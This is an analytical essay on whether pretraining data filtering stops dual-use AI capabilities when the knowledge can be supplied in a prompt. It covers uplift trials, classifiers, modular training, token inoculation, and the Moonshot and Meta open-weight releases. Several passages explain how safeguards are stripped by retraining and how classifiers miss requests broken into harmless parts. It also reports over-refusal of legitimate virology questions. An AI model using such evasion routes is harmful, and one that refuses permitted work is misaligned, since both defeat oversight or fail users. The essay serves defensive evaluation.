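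Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and few of them require much reasoning. Suppose a 1,000-word article draws its conclusion in ten words, and a filter halves the probability a model gives each of them. Halving a probability adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on that word, so the average rises by 10 × 0.69 / 1,000, or about 0.007. An increase that small is easy to overlook, even if the model can no longer reach the conclusion.

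The opposite error is also possible, because a model that has never seen the names of diseases will predict medical text badly but might reason well about a case once given a glossary. Its high loss would reflect missing vocabulary more than an inability to reason.

Rathi and Radford recognised part of this problem. Their filter directly changes which words a model learns to predict, so loss could make the filter look better than it is, and they added the exam and health questions for that reason. But those questions came without a source text, so a model could fail them because it lacked facts, reasoning ability or both. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models made up most of the difference when given an abstract, which suggests that filtering had mainly removed facts. A model trained with DETER might do worse with a supplied text, as models do after RMU, because it has learned to avoid medical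 words, and retraining tests can't show whether this happens.

Rathi and Radford's classifier detects text about medicine, although they would ideally remove text that improves medical ability. A chapter on probability may help a model interpret a medical test without mentioning medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter, and how the answer changes with scale.

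### Protein models and related families

Protein language models, which are not trained on sentences, offer a simpler test of whether related knowledge can fill a gap. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to predict hidden letters in these strings, and researchers can use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from some models' training data, using filters of different breadths. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater effect in larger models, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins.

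The pattern was similar when the models estimated the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues compared these estimates with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means that both rank the mutations identically. From the smallest model to the largest, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with one of the broader filters. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. The larger filtered model therefore gained little on viral proteins from what it had learned about other proteins.

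Knowledge of some viral families also did little to make up for the removal of others. When the researchers removed only some families, the damage stayed largely within those families. Broader filters had a larger effect, but with diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing 4.8% of entries instead of 0.11% made the effect on viral proteins about 1.6 times as large, again with little damage elsewhere.

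Some transfer did occur on the mutation task. Further training on permitted, non-viral measurements recovered part of the filtered model's lost performance on viral proteins, though it helped an unfiltered model more. Retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance with modest resources. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering was selective but not durable. They trained each model only once and stress that their tests measure performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

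This is good evidence that entanglement can be weak, but it may not carry over to language models. A protein model learns only from examples, whereas a language model also learns from definitions, explanations and general principles, which it can apply to cases missing from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues also expect that filtering may be less effective for protein models that can look up related proteins while in use.

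## Whether a source in the prompt gives a person more than the source alone

A filtered model can use a document that someone pastes into its prompt, but that person already had the document. The model makes a difference only if it helps them achieve more than they would by reading the document themselves.

### The counterfactual argument

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance* that a model with a search tool is likely to offer limited uplift, because people could use the same tool without the model. The argument is counterfactual, meaning it compares what happens with the model to what would have happened without it.

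The claim that a model gives a person little more than the source alone assumes that the person has the same access to sources as the model and can use them about as well. The first assumption is safe for a pasted document but less safe for a search tool, because a person may not know what to look for. The second is weaker still. Many people had access to the libraries that Swanson and the Livermore physicists used, but few of them could have done the same work.

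In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien wrote that the footnote had relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, which gave no obvious uplift to people who already had search tools or the relevant data. He changed his mind because of his own work. He can program, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automate his experiments around the clock. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions, such as writing and running programs, with little supervision.

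A chatbot's user still has to act on its advice, but an agent can do much of the work itself, so it can save time even for an expert who understands every source. But O'Brien's account is one person's impression of work done entirely on computers, and he did not compare it with working alone. His account shows why the footnote's reasoning can fail, but not how often it fails or whether it does so in a laboratory.

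### What a model can contribute

A model can help in several ways when a person already has a source. Suppose a teacher wants to take a class to the Lantern Museum and has a box of 400 documents from the town hall.

| Contribution | Example | What an open-book quiz measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Getting a notice that is not in the box | Nothing, because the tester supplies the text |
| Selecting | Picking the three useful notices out of 400 documents | Only whether the model can pick the relevant sentence from a short text |
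| Explaining | Making a notice's legal wording clear to the teacher | Whether the model can interpret the text, but not whether a person understands its explanation |
| Combining | Concluding from the notices that the museum closes on Tuesdays | Very little if one text contains the answer |
| Correcting errors | Pointing out that the teacher has misread a date | Nothing |
| Carrying out | Booking the visit and writing to the parents | Nothing |

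The open-book quiz in *Deep Ignorance* shows that a filtered model can take in withheld information from the prompt, which it must do before it can explain or combine that information. But the quiz had no human participants, and a non-expert with the abstract should find its questions trivial, so the model could add almost nothing to what the source alone gives a person.

A model's help matters most at the steps where the person would otherwise be likely to fail. Suppose the teacher has a 20% chance of selecting the right notices, an 80% chance of combining them correctly and a 50% chance of arranging the trip. If these chances are independent, she succeeds 8% of the time. A model that combines notices perfectly raises this only to 10%, but one that triples her chance of selecting the right notices raises it to 24%. A model that does very well on a reading test could therefore help her little,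 and a model could also help her a lot through an ability the test doesn't measure.

### Studies in which everyone had the source

The most direct way to test the counterfactual argument is to give everyone the same source and only some people a model. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a harmless task in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and social science. In 25 sessions they worked with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in the other 25 they could search the web but not use generative AI.

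Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person had started it.

The participants most often credited the agent with setting up the software (all 25 sessions) and running the code (23). They also credited it with identifying the main programs (20) and navigating the instructions and related files (19). Much of the benefit therefore came from the agent carrying out the work, which fits O'Brien's experience. The participants could do the task themselves, but the agent still roughly halved the time they needed.

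The study by Nadgir and colleagues was small, and the participants were also its authors and knew when they were using the agent. They had no independently verified answers, so they could measure speed but not whether the agent improved accuracy. They also used an ordinary model, and one trained without any data on the subject might have saved less time.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a different result when they gave people a key paper. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of computer-based biology problems. In one condition, participants had only the internet, and in the other they also had several models from 2025. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47 typically did one long task in one condition.

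Access to models raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.5 times as many right answers. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

The exception was a long task for which every participant received the central scientific paper. People without models scored 0.582 on average and people with models scored 0.534, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants had to interpret the paper instead of searching the literature, which left less for a model to add. The counterfactual argument predicts this result if a model helps mainly by finding the right source.

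The result is weak evidence for that explanation, because no group did the same task without the paper. The task also differed from the others in ways besides the paper. The researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for the human participants, and models sometimes refused to help. The researchers gave the paper to the participants but not to the models, so a model could use the paper only if it found a copy or a participant provided one.

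Zhang and colleagues also used language models to analyse what participants wrote. Access to models increased the estimated share of answers containing a major correction by 37 percentage points (uncertainty range about 6 to 67), but did not clearly change how often participants did their own research or gave their own explanations. Yet when asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants named explanations of concepts and only 12% named error detection. People may therefore be poor judges of how a model helped them, which is another reason to treat O'Brien's impression with caution.

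A model's own score can also overstate what its users gain. On LAB-Bench, one of the biology question sets, models working alone scored 0.605, while people with access to models scored 0.422. Some participants evidently did not get the best answers from the models or did not trust them when they should have. Even an open-book test with harder questions would not measure this loss unless people took part in it.

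### A randomized trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

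The main outcome was completing a sequence of three of the tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. This result provides little information because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rate they observed without models, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

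They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after the trial. It estimates that access to an AI model multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate with an AI model would be about 28%, with an interval of about 15% to 52%.

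The interval is consistent with a moderate loss, no effect or a large gain. Hong and colleagues put the probability of a gain at 85.5%. A fivefold or tenfold improvement looks implausible for novices using those models on similar tasks, but the interval does not rule out gains that large for experts or for novices using an agent from 2026.

Other measures suggest that the models helped people get started more than they helped them choose the correct materials. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with models also made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as the others. On one task, the models frequently gave wrong details.

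Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some practical skills better than text does. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), distinguishes "real uplift" in a laboratory from uplift in knowledge. It compared OpenAI's o1 model plus the internet with the internet alone, but it was too small to give a statistically significant result.

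The trial by Hong and colleagues bears on the counterfactual argument, since everyone could search for sources and only one group had models. But it did not isolate the effect of supplied documents. A model's advice could have come from its weights, from a page that a participant gave it, or from both. The trial had no group with a filtered model and no group with a model but no internet access. The estimate of 1.42 therefore covers everything the models contributed, including knowledge stored in their weights.

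### How developers define and judge uplift

Safety decisions require a threshold for unacceptable uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) propose one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift and report how an Amazon model compared with that threshold before release. They asked 527 people with limited technical training to write plans in fictional attack scenarios, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

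Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as the increase in a person's capability over what they could achieve with public tools. They measure two kinds. Generative uplift is the gain when people write a plan from scratch with the model instead of with internet search. Revisionist uplift is the gain when people use the model to improve a plan they have already written. Uplift counts as material only if both gains are statistically significant and each is at least a tenth of the scale, for example 10 points out of 100.

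The model reached this threshold in the radiological domain but not in the other three. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the work done with the model as expert-level instruction, depending on the domain. The share was highest in the chemical domain, where the model still did not reach the threshold. Good instructions therefore do not guarantee uplift. People may find equally good instructions elsewhere or fail to use the ones the model gives them.

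The revisionist comparison is the closer of the two to in-context uplift, because the person brings material and the model works on it. However, people revised their plans with the model on a second day, and no group spent a second day revising without it, so some of the improvement could come from the extra time. The threshold is also a poor test for in-context uplift because it requires both kinds of uplift. A model that greatly helped people who already had good material, but not people starting from nothing, would fall below it.

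Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon added safeguards after the test and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test. All these results are experts' assessments of written plans, because nobody could ethically carry the plans out.

Under the thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. To reach CB-2, it would have to functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Hong and colleagues' trial is relevant mainly to CB-1, because its participants were novices following established procedures.

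In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June it had also judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced actors significant uplift. So a model can provide substantial uplift and still fall below a threshold that requires it to replace an expert.

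Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But they objected that this conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of it.

Some of the developers' statements are precautions rather than findings. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's precautionary decision in 2025 to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. A developer can reasonably add safeguards before it has proof, because waiting could be the worse mistake. But such a decision is not evidence that people achieved more with the model. Hong and colleagues' main result is likewise not evidence that models give no help.

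### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared how people performed with filtered and unfiltered models, with and without sources. An experiment could do this using a harmless subject that has its own specialist literature, such as the repair of old mechanical clocks. Developers would train two models that differed only in whether their training data included documents on clock repair. Each participant would work on a faulty clock and succeed if it then kept time for a day.

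The researchers would randomly assign people to five groups. One would have a library of repair manuals and no model. The other four would have the filtered or the unfiltered model, each with or without the manuals. Nobody could use the internet, since the groups without manuals could otherwise find them there. These invented success rates, in per cent, show two possible outcomes:

| What people have | Outcome A | Outcome B |
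|---|---|---|
| Manuals alone | 30 | 30 |
| Filtered model alone | 5 | 10 |
| Filtered model and manuals | 32 | 55 |
| Unfiltered model alone | 40 | 45 |
| Unfiltered model and manuals | 45 | 60 |

The in-context uplift of the filtered model is the success rate of people who have the model and the manuals minus the rate of people who have only the manuals. It is 2 points in outcome A, where the counterfactual argument is nearly right, and 25 points in outcome B. Among people who have the manuals, those using the unfiltered model, which was trained on the subject, succeed more often than those using the filtered one, by 13 points in outcome A but only 5 in outcome B. Filtering would therefore protect little in outcome B once people had the manuals.

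Without the manuals, the unfiltered model leads the filtered one by 35 points in both outcomes, so a developer who tested the models only without the manuals could not tell the two outcomes apart.

To separate the model's help in selecting manuals from its help in combining them, the researchers could give some participants a large library and others only the few manuals they need. If the model helped much more with the large library, most of its value would come from selecting. No single manual should describe the whole repair, or the task would require little combining. The researchers could also compare a chatbot with an agent, and record how long people took as well as whether they succeeded.

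The experiment would be expensive. If 30% of people succeed with the manuals alone, each group would need about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. Five groups would need about 800 people, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The task would also need piloting to make sure a reasonable share of people could finish it.

Suitable models may be harder to get than participants. The small filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would make poor assistants, so someone would have to train a much more capable pair. Since the subject is harmless, the researchers could publish every task, manual and conversation so others could check how the model had helped.

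## Limiting use when the knowledge can be supplied

In outcome B of the imagined clock-repair experiment, people with manuals did almost as well with a model that had never been trained on the subject as with one that had. A developer who expects this outcome has to control how people use the model as well as what knowledge it contains.

### Controls on memory and controls on use

Data filtering and unlearning limit what a model knows, refusal training and classifiers limit how knowledge is used, and circuit breaking affects both. Publishing the weights also affects these controls differently.

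| Control | Acts on | Effect on a document in the prompt | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Memory | None | Lasts until someone retrains the model on the subject |
| Unlearning | Memory in theory, often only recall | Varies with the method | Retraining often brings the answers back |
| Circuit breaking | Processing of the subject | Makes the document hard to use | Even harmless retraining can undo it |
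| Refusal training | Use | The model may decline to discuss it | Users can train it away |
| Input and output classifiers | Use | Can block the document or the answer | Absent unless the new operator installs them |

The controls that can deal with a pasted document are the least likely to last once anyone can download the model. Developers who host their models on their own computers therefore have options that developers of open-weight models lack.

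### How classifiers judge a conversation

Developers train a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden text. The classifier scores each new text, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden text but also blocks more harmless text. An input classifier can check the pages that a search tool fetches as well as the user's messages.

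A data filter runs before training, so it has no effect on a leaflet that a visitor pastes in a year later. An input classifier can check the leaflet at that point. If the visitor instead pastes the Lantern Museum's three notices, the input classifier may find nothing to block, because none of them states the closing day. An output classifier can still block the reply "The museum is closed on Tuesdays", whether the model remembered the day, read it or worked it out.

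The output classifier has nothing to flag if the reply is harmless too. Suppose a visitor asks only for a translation of the tour poster. He may be planning a visit, or he may intend to combine the poster with the other notices himself. The translation is the same in both cases, so the classifier would have to infer his purpose to tell them apart.

A little probability shows how weak the evidence about purpose can be. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a visitor is after the secret day, once he has made a request, are

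odds after = odds before × (share of secret-seekers who make the request / share of other visitors who make it).

Suppose one visitor in 100,000 wants to find out the secret day, and half of these secret-seekers ask about the poster, as do a quarter of ordinary visitors. Asking about the poster then only doubles the odds that a visitor is a secret-seeker, to about 2 in 100,000. If the same shares apply to the council's list and the voucher, and people ask about each one independently, the odds for someone who asks about all three are about 8 in 100,000. Blocking everyone who did so would stop 12,500 ordinary visitors for each secret-seeker. If half of the secret-seekers instead made a request that only one ordinary visitor in 100,000 made, blocking it would stop just two ordinary visitors for each secret-seeker. Classifiers work best when the text is unusual and incriminating, so they work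 less well on a set of harmless parts.

Looking at the whole conversation helps, but it requires the developer to process more text and keep more of what people write. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* concedes that classifiers and refusal training are hard to make robust without making a model worse at harmless requests. Laboratory scores may not reveal this problem, just as the scores of Chen and colleagues' classifiers did not reliably show how well the classifiers filtered real documents.

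### A compartment for dual-use knowledge

A virologist designing a vaccine may need the same knowledge that a developer wants to keep from the public. With data filtering, the developer would have to train one model for the virologist and another for everyone else. AE Studio, a software company, worked with Anthropic on Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a way to get both models from a single training run.

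GRAM adds extra neurons, the small computing units of a neural network, to every layer of the model. It divides them into groups called modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge. The model learns from general text in the usual way. When it trains on a text about virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the training program freezes the general weights and adjusts only the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep in a version for a vetted laboratory.

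With four categories that can each be switched on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. The first test used a small model and children's stories labelled by topic. Each version performed almost identically to a model trained from scratch without the missing topics. The researchers then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering the data would have, and did not reduce general performance.

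When the researchers retrained the model on a small amount of the removed material, it resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model, while an unlearning method applied after training was easy to reverse. GRAM also matched filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deleting a module made a bigger difference in larger models.

GRAM's main advantage over filtering is therefore flexibility, and it probably shares filtering's weaknesses. Deleting the virology module doesn't stop anyone from pasting in a virology paper. If the developer wrongly labels a virology text as general, knowledge from it can end up in the general weights. Anthropic also notes that the tests measured how well the models predicted text instead of how well they did real tasks, and that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.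 It has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

Before releasing a model's weights openly, a developer could delete the modules. This protection should last about as long as filtering would. If the developer instead published the modules with instructions to leave them off, anyone could turn them on.

### Teaching the answer together with the refusal

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it must refuse to give. Their method, token inoculation, therefore teaches the hazardous material to a finished model instead of removing it.

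In the first of the method's two stages, the model trains on the collection of biology papers that WMDP's makers assembled for unlearning. A program scores each sentence by whether its wording is closer to a set of manipulation terms or clinical terms. It puts a marker, the inoculation token, before the sentences that score above a threshold, which make up 40.5% of the collection. In the second stage, the model trains on 2,000 hazardous questions, each with two responses, and learns to give the hazardous answer after the marker and to refuse without it. For the Lantern Museum, the model would learn to answer "Tuesday" after the marker and to decline otherwise. The provider leaves the marker out when it runs the model for the public, so the model refuses.

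The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. In one of them, the models had to answer in their own words, and a language model judged whether each response was correct, incorrect or a refusal. Three language models also judged whether responses to hazardous questions contained usable detail, and a response counted if any of them thought so. The results, in per cent, were:

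| Method | Hazardous questions: correct | Hazardous questions: refused | Hazardous questions: usable detail | Virology questions: correct | Virology questions: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training alone | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 2.5 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

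The virology questions come from MMLU, and the model is supposed to answer them. Refusal training alone made it refuse nearly half of them. Token inoculation reduced the refusal rate to 30.1%, which is still high enough to frustrate a virologist. The two unlearning methods led to almost no refusals, but the models gave wrong answers instead, and more of these answers contained usable detail than the responses after token inoculation did.

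Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one number, their harmonic mean, which is an average that is low if either value is low. Safety is the share of correct hazardous answers that the method eliminated, 1 − 5.3/42.7 = 0.876. Usefulness is the share of correct virology answers that remained, 29.5/34.3 = 0.860. The method scores 0.868, compared with 0.760 for refusal training alone and 0.759 for RMU. The measure weights both goals equally, so a developer who worried more about misuse might prefer refusal training alone, which left about half as many responses with usable detail.

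On multiple-choice questions, token inoculation lowered the model's score on WMDP's hazardous biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, but lowered its average on three parts of MMLU only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The WMDP score is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The four other models ended with WMDP scores between 17.4% and 30.2%, and two of them lost more than a fifth of their MMLU score.

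To test whether knowledge makes refusals more precise, Lee and colleagues trained models on data in which 30% to 100% of the hazardous answers were correct. Models that knew more of the hazardous subject were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing virology ones. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. This moderately supports the explanation and suggests a possible drawback of filtering, since a model that never learned a subject may be worse at recognising which questions about it are dangerous.

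Users who typed the marker into their questions gained nothing, and the model refused slightly more often. But the method assumes the provider controls the system, and Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude people who have the weights. The hazardous answers are still in those weights, so token inoculation is a poor choice for an open-weight release. The scores also come from questions asked without a source text, so they don't show what the model would do if someone supplied one.

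### A database for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggested taking advantage of a filtered model's ability to understand documents containing knowledge it was not taught. A developer could give everyone the same filtered model but let only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use documents. When a vetted biologist asked a question, a search tool would find the relevant papers and add them to the prompt.

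This would be easier to change than either GRAM or token inoculation. The developer could add a paper or withdraw someone's access without retraining, and could keep a record of what each person looked up. The open-book results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest that the model could use a single paper, but a biologist would more often need several at once. The developer would also have to leave out circuit breaking, or switch it off for trusted users.

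The database protects only documents that are not available elsewhere. Anyone who already has a paper, or can find it on the web, can give it to the public model. The proposal therefore works best for unpublished or hard-to-find material, or when the main difficulty is selecting the right papers. A trusted user could also copy documents and pass them on, just as someone with access to GRAM's virology module could pass on its answers. All three approaches depend on how well the developer can decide whom to trust, which is harder in cybersecurity than in virology because so many people have good reasons to look for flaws in software.

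### The redundancy argument

In the online discussion of Anthropic's reasons for not relying on filtering, one participant argued that filtering would be unnecessary even if it worked perfectly. Even if a filter removed every trace of a dangerous subject, removed no useful knowledge and withstood every attempt at retraining, the model could still reach the subject through search, tools and reasoning. To prevent this, the developer would have to either train the model not to use such material or monitor it while people use it. But if either method works well enough to stop the model from using supplied knowledge, it should also stop the model from using remembered knowledge, and the developer no longer needs the filter.

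The conclusion follows if the controls on use are perfect. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and its classifiers stop 95 of them. If three of the remaining five can't find a source for the filtered knowledge, the filter stops them, and two people succeed instead of five. If the classifiers had stopped all 100, the filter would have added nothing. Real classifiers make mistakes, so filtering can still help.

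How much it helps depends on whether the two defences fail for the same people. Someone who can get past a classifier may also be good at finding sources, in which case the filter might stop only one of the five. O'Brien and colleagues' results support both possibilities, since filtering and circuit breaking complemented each other but still failed against a combined attack.

Filtering can also make a classifier's task easier. When a model remembers a dangerous subject, a short, innocent-looking question may be enough to produce a dangerous reply, and only the output classifier receives clear evidence of the danger. If the model has to get the information from a document, the document also passes through the input classifier. This advantage disappears when the model can infer the answer from harmless sources.

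The redundancy argument is most convincing for a hosted model whose filter would remove a lot of useful science. It assumes that someone is monitoring the model, which isn't true of downloaded weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people have posted thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Leaving knowledge out of the weights may then be the only protection that remains. But without monitoring, nobody can stop a user from supplying that knowledge.

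### What Moonshot withheld from Kimi

Two large open-weight releases in October 2026 show how companies handle this. On 24 October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping the model's general programming skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November and said it did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

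Moonshot compared the model with a similar version that had no such restrictions. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, the restricted model scored 81.0% and the unrestricted one 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. Because the two versions were otherwise similar, the difference probably comes from the missing material. But the difference is small. Although the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, the restricted model still succeeded about four times out of five.

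There are at least two likely reasons. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says that Moonshot removed the material from mid-training, a later phase of training on selected text, and from reinforcement learning. If the company did not filter the first and largest phase, the model could have learned a great deal about security there. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both phases of their training.

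The other reason is that someone who understands programming well can often find a flaw in a program by working out what the code does, without having read about that kind of flaw before. The model reads the code during the test, and Moonshot deliberately kept the programming skills that make this inference possible. Removing documents about security is therefore likely to have less effect than removing documents about hazardous biology, where an answer may depend on a measurement that the model can't derive.

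ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledged the model can still identify security flaws, but claimed it is less capable at this than other advanced models. Moonshot also argued that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Both claims may be true, but the second gives Moonshot a reason not to filter much more strictly, since a model has to be able to find flaws to help anyone repair them.

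The restricted model also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, which American and British government evaluators had already tested, on the company's test. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such tasks. Filtering may therefore have slowed the growth of Kimi's abilities, but the newer weights are still more capable than the older ones.

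### What Meta reported about Muse Spark Open

On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta did additional safety training because of the risks of open weights. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and results that met the company's own thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention data filtering.

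In April, Meta credited the first Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. Muse Spark Open is the open-weight version of Muse Spark, so Meta may have trained it on the same filtered data, but has not confirmed this in either announcement. Whether it did matters because filtered data would be the most durable of the three measures once anyone can download the model.

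A company can test for this weakness before it releases a model. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous someone could make it. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes with every new release and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

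Meta also limits what it releases. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model. Withholding them lets Meta keep monitoring the model and improving its safeguards, whatever knowledge the model contains.

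### O'Brien's warning and the replies

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien warned that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, because users can retrain them or give them the missing information in a prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and that *Deep Ignorance* had encouraged them by being too optimistic. He thought the paper should have emphasized more how filtering fails. He wrote that strict filtering may work for a while, but not as models become more capable.

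One reader asked O'Brien which companies he meant, since open-weight developers had published little about filtering. Another argued that the warning was misplaced because the companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway. O'Brien cited Kimi K3.1 Pro in reply. Moonshot's own results looked weak to him, but according to the headlines the company had curbed the model's hacking ability, and he found it hard to believe that such a capable model was inconsequential. His critic replied that the weights Moonshot eventually published might be for a less capable model than the one it was demonstrating.

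Outsiders can settle that last point by testing the weights once they are public. The Kimi results already support O'Brien's concern that people can trust a filter more than its measured effect justifies. They are weaker evidence that filtering can't work, because Moonshot may have filtered only the later phases of training, and because the model could work out much of what it needed in this subject from the code.

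O'Brien wants developers to fund research into models that can't learn a dangerous subject through retraining or reason about it when given the facts. He thinks this needs new science because making existing methods stricter won't be enough.
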